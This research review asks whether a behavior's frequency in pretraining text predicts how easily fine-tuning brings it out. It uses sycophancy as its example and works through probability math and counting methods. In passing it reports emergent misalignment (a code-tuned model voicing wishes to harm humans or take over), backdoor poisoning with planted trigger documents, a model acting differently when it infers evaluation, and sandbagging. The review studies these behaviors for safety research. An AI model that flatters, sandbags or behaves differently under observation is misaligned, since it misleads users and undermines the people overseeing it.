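# Does the frequency of a behavior in pretraining data predict how easily fine-tuning brings it out?

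## The question and the ideas it depends on

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of general text. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the network on much less material until it behaves like an assistant. The pretraining text includes people lying, flattering each other, playing characters and helping with things they should not help with, and some of these behaviors are far more common than others. Researchers in AI safety would like to know whether a behavior that is common in the pretraining text takes less fine-tuning to bring out, and more to remove, than a rare one.

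Sycophancy is a good running example. A sycophantic model praises a weak poem because the user wrote it, or abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects. People do both, so pretraining text surely contains plenty of sycophancy, along with plenty of blunt criticism. Developers generally want candor, but carelessly chosen training examples or rewards can make a model more sycophantic.

### From raw text to an assistant

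Few developers publish how much data each training stage uses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives these figures. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The next stage, midtraining, used the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

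The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, explains that a base model does not follow instructions and reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately. Given a question, it might produce an answer, or it might produce four more questions, as on an exam paper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand many characters, which it calls personas, to write them. If the text so far looks like a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is something a helpful assistant would write, so a base model can serve as a crude assistant without fine-tuning. It can also flatter without fine-tuning, and has some starting probability of doing so in any given context.

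Post-training changes those probabilities, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished responses, and training makes those responses more probable. A developer could produce a sycophant this way by writing a few hundred conversations in which the assistant gives in to the user. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer or a second model trained on human rankings. RL would produce a sycophant if the scorer gave agreement higher scores and the model sometimes agreed. SFT can therefore train a model on a response it would never have written, whereas RL on its own uses only the model's attempts.

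Current practice complicates this picture. SFT for the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 330 billion tokens, which is a large amount even though it is only about 2% of what came before it. Base models are also no longer trained only on what people wrote. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, and midtraining included records of AI agents at work, in the same chat format the finished assistant uses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) likewise included instructions and worked reasoning in its 100 billion tokens of midtraining, which followed up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now routinely go through a midtraining stage. Developers therefore partly decide how often a behavior appears in the data, and a modern base model may have been trained on many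 examples of polite assistants before any fine-tuning.

### Cost, spread and removal

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant praises bad poems. "How easily does sycophancy come out?" could mean several things, and discussions often don't distinguish them.

The effect of fine-tuning on a behavior can be measured in several ways. One is how many examples, training steps or attempts it takes before the model praises, say, 90% of bad poems. Another is how far the behavior spreads to other tasks. The same model might now praise bad business plans, or agree that 7 times 8 is 54, though no training example involved either. The last is how hard the behavior is to remove, meaning how much further training it takes to bring the rate back down and whether it stays down. A behavior that no longer appears in ordinary tests may still return after a few more training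 steps.

An early experiment suggests that a behavior can appear after few fine-tuning examples without extending to all the prompts where it is wanted. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which paired a toxic or malicious request with a full or partial refusal. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. A developer who tested only blunt requests would have missed this weakness. The test was small, and without the untuned model's score on the same prompts, we cannot tell how much of the 80% was due to the 13 examples.

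The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than anyone intended. Emergent misalignment (EM) is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also produced text expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

Prevalence, the frequency of a behavior in the pretraining data, could predict one of these outcomes and not another. A natural guess is that common behaviors take less fine-tuning to bring out, because they start from a higher probability. Training on a common behavior might change the model's other behavior less than training on a rare one. Marks and colleagues propose that a training example shifts a model toward the sort of character who would have produced it. All kinds of people flatter, so a flattering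 reply is weak evidence about the speaker's character, and training on it might change little besides the flattery. Hardly anyone slips security holes into a stranger's code, so doing it is much stronger evidence. A common behavior may also be hard to remove without affecting things the developer wants to keep, such as ordinary courtesy. These are only guesses, but they show why a result about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for the others.

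### Knowledge and propensity

A model's knowledge is what it can state or carry out, such as the boiling point of water or the steps of long division. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways. Sycophancy is almost purely a propensity, because a model that gives the right sum and then retracts it under pressure plainly doesn't lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

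Frequency means something different for facts and for propensities. For an obscure fact, it is the number of documents that contain the fact. If none do, fine-tuning may have nothing to bring out. For a propensity, it is how often text shows one response to a situation rather than another, such as praise rather than criticism when someone shows a friend a bad poem. Any large corpus contains some of both, so the base model can write either reply, and fine-tuning only has to change how often it writes one of them.

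Some evidence suggests that propensities take a shallower change to bring out than capabilities do. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, changed only the last layer of a base model, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. That was enough to match a fully aligned model on safety and low toxicity, but not on grade-school mathematics or TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The TruthfulQA gap doesn't fit a clean split between propensity and capability, because a model can know the truth and still repeat the falsehood. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also found that retraining only this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so some of the gap may come from the method. The direction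 of the result is still believable, and it is a reason not to assume that findings about mathematics or chess carry over to flattery.

### Text that shows and text that describes

Counting sycophancy in pretraining data requires deciding which kinds of text to include. Some text shows sycophancy, such as a forum thread in which six people gush over a terrible drawing. Other text describes it, such as a psychology article on why subordinates flatter their bosses. A novel can do both if it includes a flatterer's dialogue and the narrator's contempt for him.

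Descriptions of a behavior in training data can change what a model does, as demonstrations can. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but on no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the trained model answered in German. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it learned or could infer that it was being evaluated.

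In both cases the description was of the character that the model went on to play, and that is probably the important detail. A model that has to predict what a chatbot will write next can learn more from an essay complaining that chatbots flatter their users than from an essay about courtiers who flatter. By this reasoning, a few thousand articles deploring AI sycophancy might do more to produce it than a much larger number of insincere birthday messages, although a raw count would rank the birthday messages higher.

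### Why frequency might matter, and why it might not

The simple case for a link is that fine-tuning selects among responses the model can already produce. Pretraining leaves the model assigning some probability to each of a wide range of responses, and fine-tuning raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. A response that starts with a higher probability needs a smaller increase.

For one common form of RL this can be made exact. The training aims for high reward but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal outcome as

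$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ is the probability after training, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the base model. The starting probability multiplies the reward term, so a rarer behavior needs a larger reward advantage to become common. If the base model flatters once in 100 replies and is otherwise candid, flattery becomes as likely as candor when its reward advantage reaches $\beta \ln 99$, or about 4.6$\beta$. If the base model flatters once in 10,000 replies, the required advantage is about 9.2$\beta$. Flattery that is a hundred times rarer needs only about twice the reward advantage in this example, because the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the starting odds against it.

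The formula describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. It leaves out the difficulty of finding a rare behavior during training, which could make rare behaviors much harder to bring out than the formula implies. It also stops applying when the starting probability is effectively zero. Li and Liu use that boundary to separate eliciting a capability the model could already reach from creating one it could not. They argue that SFT and RL can each do either, depending on where the candidate responses come from.

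However, fine-tuning sometimes helps most on tasks where the base model shows the least ability. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints saved at intervals during the pretraining of a small model and fine-tuned each one with 6,000 examples per task. On some tasks, including one-sentence news summaries and judging whether one statement follows from another, the untuned model never improved during pretraining, and these tasks gained most from fine-tuning. This is partly because a task the model already does well has little left to gain. Pretraining may still have taught the model something relevant to these tasks, since the same study found that extra pretraining improved the model in ways that became visible only after fine-tuning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar mixture in models trained on chess.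 On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

A second objection applies to propensities in particular. A model trained on a lot of flattery should be good at telling it from honest praise, and that may help training steer the model away from flattery. Studies of models' internals offer some support. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an internal feature for sycophancy, which was strongly active on pretraining text in which humans flatter. Artificially raising the feature made the assistant flatter. Later research found that training data can push such internal directions up or down. If pretraining creates the feature and fine-tuning can adjust it either way, then more flattery in the pretraining data might make sycophancy easier both to produce and to suppress.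 The studies show that the feature exists, but not whether more examples of flattery would make it more useful for controlling sycophancy.

### The early history of the "surfacing" claim

The idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already in the base model is older than most of the evidence for it. In 2021, researchers were already getting assistant-like behavior from base models by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback. It suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that fine-tuning had used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could have taught the model relatively little that was new.

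Zhou and colleagues named the idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in May 2023. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. These came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly 1/440,000 of the supervised fine-tuning data for the largest K2-Horizon model. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* later got strong assistant behavior from base models using carefully chosen prompts and no fine-tuning.

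Later in 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for the mechanism in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one setup, they built a small network that could count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could keep its old counter and add a constant. They found that fine-tuning tended to produce shortcuts like this, adding a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still intact. When fine-tuning seemed to have removed an ability, a few more training steps brought it back. The networks were toys, but experiments on a model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results.

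Critics disputed the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that reasoning performance kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, well past the point where style stopped changing, and that post-training could help a model learn new facts. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

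Much of that quarrel was over what "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since proposed measuring it as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the pretrained model. Their estimates are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist, but some are very low. The untuned models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best score can take a much longer program. One smaller model's score leveled off only at around 6 gigabytes. Both camps were therefore partly right, since a very short program can be enough for a good score even if the best score may require a very long one.

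This early work is limited as a guide to sycophancy because most of it did not vary the pretraining data. OpenAI and Zhou and colleagues each started from an existing model and showed that a little fine-tuning had a large effect. They could not determine whether the behaviors that emerged so easily did so because they had been common in the pretraining data. Testing that requires changing how often a behavior appears and then pretraining again. Jain and colleagues could do this because they used data from artificial grammars, which let them control how often everything occurred.

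## From frequency in text to probability in the base model

To test whether fine-tuning brings out common behaviors more easily, a researcher needs to measure how often a behavior appears in the pretraining data and how likely the base model is to produce it before fine-tuning. Researchers can measure both for facts. The frequency of flattery or deception is harder to measure, and it can be a poor predictor of how likely the base model is to flatter or deceive.

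### Counting facts

The most basic method is to count exact strings. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that researchers can search to find how often a phrase occurs. The search runs on tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space can change the count by changing how a word splits into tokens. *Counting Clues* (2025) used the tool to count medical terms that occur together, and notes that the tool finds two terms together only within a window of 1,000 tokens. The tool in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts the documents that mention a word or a combination of words. These methods need the training data, which most developers keep private, so most studies of this kind use open models such as OLMo.

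People can state a fact in many ways, so researchers usually count the passages that contain both of the names it connects, such as "France" and "Paris" for "the capital of France is Paris". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for some 10,000 names, which took 900 processors about a day. This method also counts passages that mention both names but say nothing about capitals. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its own version, which counts by sentence. The method also misses passages that use another name for the same thing. *LMEnt* (2025) reduces that error by counting mentions of an entity rather than a string. Still, Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work that found co-occurrence to be a fairly accurate proxy for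 statements of the fact.

### Counting behavior

No such shortcut exists for flattery. "What a lovely poem" is flattery only if the speaker thinks the poem is bad, and the text rarely shows what the speaker thinks. Lies have the same problem, since a good lie looks like a sincere statement. Merullo and colleagues left out even fairly simple non-factual associations. For example, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

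Keyword lists are better at finding subjects than behaviors. A list of AI-related terms can find most pages that discuss AI, but a list containing "flattery" and "sycophant" would mostly find descriptions of flattery, because people flattering someone seldom use those words. Some evidence also suggests that the frequency of a concept's name is a poor guide to how a model learns the concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared how often the names of abstract criteria appeared in the corpus with how models acquired the criteria. The criteria fell into three groups with different scaling patterns, but the names in each group typically occurred about a million times, so frequency did not distinguish the groups.

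Classifiers can take more of the text into account. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a very large language model to sort web pages into 24 formats, such as news article or creative writing, then trained a small model to imitate it across 200 billion tokens with less compute. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one chose the same format 92% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the format with the least agreement. That is accurate enough to estimate how much of the web is fiction, but far too inaccurate for a rare behavior. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains deliberate deception, and a classifier catches every such document but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 documents, it would flag about 101, of which about 100 would be false alarms.

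A newer approach uses the model's own activations to measure training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to pick one of two answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations with the agreeing answer and with the disagreeing one, then averaged the differences across prompts to get a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activations made two of their three models clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies but barely affected the third. They then measured how strongly samples of training data pointed in that direction.

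Pretraining text scored lowest of all the training stages they measured, with essentially no samples in the most sycophantic tail. The web may still contain flattery, because the score averages over a whole sample and one gushing comment on a long page barely changes it. The highest-scoring datasets also tended to contain words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measure probably picks up cheerful tone as well as insincere agreement. It is a reasonable way to compare datasets, but it can't be used to count the sycophantic passages in them.

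### What frequency does to knowledge

Researchers established the link between frequency and knowledge well before 2025. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested models on arithmetic and unit conversion in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent 10% of terms than on the least frequent 10%, even though the problems required the same method. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of relevant pretraining documents, and gave causal as well as correlational evidence. For models that link images and text, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that performance on a concept improved linearly only as the number of examples grew exponentially, so going from 100 examples to 1,000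 helped about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Later experiments controlled how often a model saw each fact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, invented 20,000 people, scattered their biographies through a billion-token training mixture, and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Their small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) estimated that a larger model, with about a billion parameters, robustly learned the facts in a fictional text only when the text made up about 0.003% of the training data.

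Frequency also affects what a model can learn later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining existing models on updated documents and found that an entity's frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about it. Models never learned the facts about some rare entities, and they learned facts about common entities but soon forgot them.

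Other results show that a simple count can be a crude predictor. *LMEnt* found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot, and that when a fact first appeared in training may also matter. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a model then answered questions about them. If familiarity with the names helped, performance should have dropped most on documents with common names. The correlation between average name frequency and the drop was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Average name frequency is a rough proxy for how well a model knows what a document says, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of exposure, but it is a reason not to expect much from word counts.

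### Frequency and linear representations

Frequency also seems to affect the form in which a model stores a fact. Merullo and colleagues studied relations such as country to capital, and asked whether one simple formula could stand in for the model's many layers of computation:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the model's internal representation of the subject (France) and $\mathbf{o}$ is the representation from which it produces the answer (Paris). The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every country. The researchers estimated them from eight examples per relation. They then used the formula to edit a subject's representation so that the model would give a different answer, such as Rome, and recorded how often the edit worked.

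Success on this test correlated strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82). On average, it exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. This held regardless of when in pretraining a relation passed the threshold. The results suggest that larger models need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

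A model can know facts without storing them this neatly. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. But the editing test succeeded only 44% of the time.

If the sycophancy feature that Marks and colleagues describe forms the way these representations of facts do, a model needs thousands of examples before fine-tuning has a clean direction to adjust. Nobody has shown that this threshold applies to propensities as well as facts. If it does, it could matter for an unusual behavior, such as an AI hiding its abilities during a test, but it would matter little for flattery, which surely appears far more than 4,000 times in any web corpus.

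### Share or absolute count

A thousand documents make up a large share of a small corpus but a tiny share of one with 15 trillion tokens. Anyone extrapolating from small experiments therefore needs to know whether the share or the count matters.

The best evidence that a behavior's count matters more than its share of the data comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more training text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%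 for the largest.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that how much a model memorizes from a dataset can depend heavily on that dataset's share of the training mixture. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost nothing, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb once the share passed about 30%.

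They attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces prediction error most. Below some frequency, storing a biography reduces error less than using that capacity for the rest of the web data. In support of this, they found that a model could learn more after they removed half of the biographies. The biographies' total share of the data stayed the same, so each remaining person appeared twice as often, and accuracy on a set of 1.28 million people rose from near zero to 37%.

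The two results need not conflict. Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as model size $M$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/M^{1.15}$. From the smallest to the largest model in the poisoning study, size increases about 22-fold, so the minimum frequency should fall about 35-fold. The amount of training text also increases about 22-fold, so the number of documents needed should fall by only about a third, which is close to constant. However, the rule comes from experiments on biographies and may not hold for a trigger phrase.

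Neither experiment closely resembles sycophancy. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it. Flattery, however, appears in situations where other documents show people responding differently. If 250 documents show someone praising a friend's bad poem and 25,000 show someone criticizing it, a model that predicts text well should give praise a probability of about 1%. Models trained on artificial puzzle worlds copy their corpus's frequencies in roughly this way. A fixed number of examples may be enough for a model to learn that a response exists, while the response's share among similar situations determines how often the model produces it.

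### Why the context matters

Because a base model always continues a particular passage, what counts is the probability of a behavior given that passage. The overall frequency is a weighted average over all the kinds of text in the corpus:

$$P(\text{behavior}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P(\text{behavior} \mid c)$$

where $c$ is a kind of text, $P(c)$ is its share of the corpus, and the last term is the rate of the behavior within it.

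Deliberate lying, for example, is common in fiction and rare in reference material. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the text in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labeled. The formats most like an assistant's replies made up 2.0%: question-and-answer forums (0.8%), customer support (0.8%) and lists of frequently asked questions (0.4%). Nobody has measured the rates of lying, so the ones in this table are invented for illustration.

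| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Assumed share of passages with a lie | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 5% | 0.095% |
| Assistant-like formats | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| Everything else | 96.1% | 0.1% | 0.096% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | | 0.19% |

Lies appear in about 19 of every 10,000 passages overall, but in only one of every 10,000 assistant-like passages. Fiction makes up less than 2% of the text but contains half of the lies. Using the overall rate as the model's starting probability of lying to a user would therefore give an estimate about 19 times too high.

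Filtering the corpus can widen the gap between how often lying appears overall and how often it appears in assistant-like text. Wettig and colleagues also studied a popular quality filter that selects pages resembling a reference set of mostly chatbot conversations. It raised the share of creative writing to 5.4% and the combined share of the three assistant-like formats to 3.8%. With the same assumed rates, the overall frequency of lying nearly doubles to 0.36%, while the frequency within assistant-like text stays at 0.01%.

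Fiction can still affect the assistant if the model is uncertain which kind of text it is continuing. Suppose the probability of a lie is 0.01% in assistant-like text and 5% in fiction, and the model assigns a 1% probability to a support conversation being a scene from a novel. The overall probability of a lie is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%, six times the rate in assistant-like text alone. Stories about deceptive AI systems are a particular concern because they can look like real transcripts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that predicting what a speaker does requires the situation as well as the persona.

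Studies of ordinary language suggest that context can override raw frequency. The word "may" can express permission or possibility, and *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favored the sense that was more common in their training data. Their preferences correlated with frequency only when the surrounding words did not settle the meaning. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that a small model's word probabilities matched raw word frequencies most closely after about 268 million tokens of training. The match weakened with further training and was also weaker in larger models. A plausible reason is that better models make more use of context.

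The same distinction may explain an odd result about sycophancy. Although pretraining text scored lowest on the sycophancy direction, Yang and colleagues found that base models already behaved sycophantically. When a user pushed back on a correct answer, the three base models switched to a wrong one 59% to 78% of the time. On questions of opinion, they sided with the user about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Sycophancy may be rare in the corpus overall but still likely in a conversation where someone has just insisted on being right. Base models are also unreliable, so they may have switched answers because they had low confidence in the correct one.

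A single figure for "the base model's sycophancy" is therefore not very meaningful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used short dialogues and third-person stories to bring out traits in base models. Researchers who estimate a starting probability should state which prompts the estimate covers. For a model that will become an assistant, the most relevant prompts look like conversations with an assistant.

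### Estimating very small probabilities

The obvious way to measure a behavior's starting probability on a fixed prompt is to sample many replies and count how many show it. This works for common behaviors such as flattery, but rare ones require many more replies. If a model lies in one reply out of 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes a remedy called importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the behavior and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

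Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behavior. Besides sampling repeatedly, they wrote out one specific reply, such as "This poem is perfect" for flattery, and multiplied the probabilities that the model gives each token. This takes one pass through the model and can detect probabilities far too small to find by sampling. However, it misses every other wording of the flattery, so it gives only a lower limit on the behavior's total probability. They also measured the probability of just a key word in the specified reply, which is higher but assumes the model has already written the words before it.

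A low average across prompts can hide a few prompts with a much higher probability. Jones and colleagues therefore looked at the top of the distribution and asked how the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. They converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it.

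For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a lie, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the straight line continues, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore have about a 2% chance of producing a lie, although no prompt in the test set came close to that.

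They tried the method on several Claude models, including two base models, using requests for dangerous information. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is crude, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did worse and underestimated the danger more often. The forecasts depend heavily on ten data points, and they assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't true when a user is looking for a weakness.

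Even a rare behavior is likely to appear if the model writes enough replies. If every reply has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a lie, the chance of at least one lie in 10,000 replies is about 63%. Training that samples many replies and rewards some of them could therefore find a behavior that an ordinary evaluation would miss.

Fine-tuning may preserve only part of a base model's starting point. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine data mixtures and compared their confidence on benchmark questions before and after SFT. The average correlation was 0.66 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.41 for models with a billion.

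## Supervised fine-tuning and the cost of a rare behavior

Researchers can use a behavior's estimated starting probability to calculate roughly how much SFT should make it common. Rarity increases this amount less than one might expect. Consistent with this, experiments show that a little SFT can bring out behaviors a model almost never exhibits. But they also show that the starting probability can be a poor predictor of how much SFT is needed, and that training on a rare behavior can have side effects that training on a common one does not.

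### The simplest case

Suppose a model either flatters or doesn't, and a single number $z$ sets its probability of flattering:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This number is the log-odds of flattery, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It is 0 when $p$ is 50%, about −4.6 when $p$ is 1%, and about −9.2 when $p$ is 0.01%.

A developer now fine-tunes the model on examples that all show flattery. The standard training objective is to minimize $-\ln p$, which is large when an example surprises the model. Each step pushes $z$ upward, and Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, show that the size of the push is $1-p$. Let $t$ be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting that scales each step. If the steps are small, then

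$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1-p = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

Rearranging gives $(1+e^{z})\,dz = dt$, and integrating from the starting value $z_0$ gives

$$t = (z - z_0) + (e^{z} - e^{z_0})$$

Flattery reaches 50% when $z = 0$, so the cost of getting there is

$$t_{50} = 1 - z_0 - e^{z_0}$$

| Starting probability | Cost to reach 50% | Cost to reach 90% | Cost to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13.3 | 105.7 |
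| 1% | 5.6 | 15.8 | 108.2 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 20.4 | 112.8 |
| 0.000001% | 19.4 | 29.6 | 122.0 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, flattery takes about 56 steps to reach 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 102 if it starts at 0.01%. A behavior 100 times rarer therefore takes less than twice as many steps. While flattery is rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, so $z$ rises at nearly the same speed from either starting point. The distance it has to rise grows with the logarithm of the odds against flattery. For higher targets the starting point matters even less, because most of the steps come at the end, when the model already gives the examples a high probability and each one has little effect.

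This illustration makes strong assumptions. It treats flattery as a yes-or-no choice, with the same odds on every prompt and no training data that discourages it. It also uses plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use optimizers that rescale each update, so the ratios in the table are more informative than the step counts.

Some evidence supports using one number for a whole behavior. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied published cases in which fine-tuning had generalized surprisingly far beyond its examples. In many of them, fine-tuning had essentially added the same vector to the model's activations for every prompt, which steered the model toward a general concept.

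However, the same shift in $z$ can change a behavior's probability by different amounts in different contexts. Suppose flattery starts at 1% when a user shares a poem and at 0.01% when a user asks about taxes, and fine-tuning adds the same amount to $z$ in both cases. When flattery reaches 50% on poems, it will be only about 1% on taxes, a hundredfold increase that a small test could easily miss.

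Two replies that start out equally likely can need different amounts of training, because a reply is a sequence of tokens and its probability can depend on more than one choice. Suppose a flattering reply has a probability of 0.01% because it depends on two separate choices, each with a probability of 1%. If training adjusts both at once, the reply reaches 50% after about 7.9 units of training, compared with 10.2 for a reply that is equally rare but depends on a single choice.

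### When the push on rare tokens helps

Rarity makes a behavior only mildly harder to train because of the standard objective. Li and colleagues also tested an alternative that minimizes $-p$, for which the push on $z$ is $p(1-p)$. At a starting probability of 0.01%, the standard push is almost 1 and the alternative push is about 0.0001, so a model trained with the alternative learns little from examples to which it assigns very low probability. The same factor appears in simple forms of RL, where it makes rare behaviors take far more training to bring out.

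Which of the two objectives worked better depended on what the model had already learned. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in a set of mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. The average was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles involving large letters drawn with ordinary characters. This order roughly matches how well the pretraining data covered each domain. About a quarter of the pretraining tokens for Llama 3, another model tested, related to mathematics, while Li and colleagues describe the puzzles as absent from pretraining data.

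The standard objective worked better on the puzzles, and the two were about equal on medical reasoning. On mathematics, the alternative was clearly better. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 20.2% to 36.5%, compared with 22.7% for the standard objective. Skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 worked slightly better still, at 38.2%. When a model is already good at a task, the surprising tokens in a demonstration are probably often quirks of the person or program that wrote it, and standard SFT pushes the model hardest to copy them. Surprising tokens contain what the model needs to learn when it has no useful knowledge of the task.

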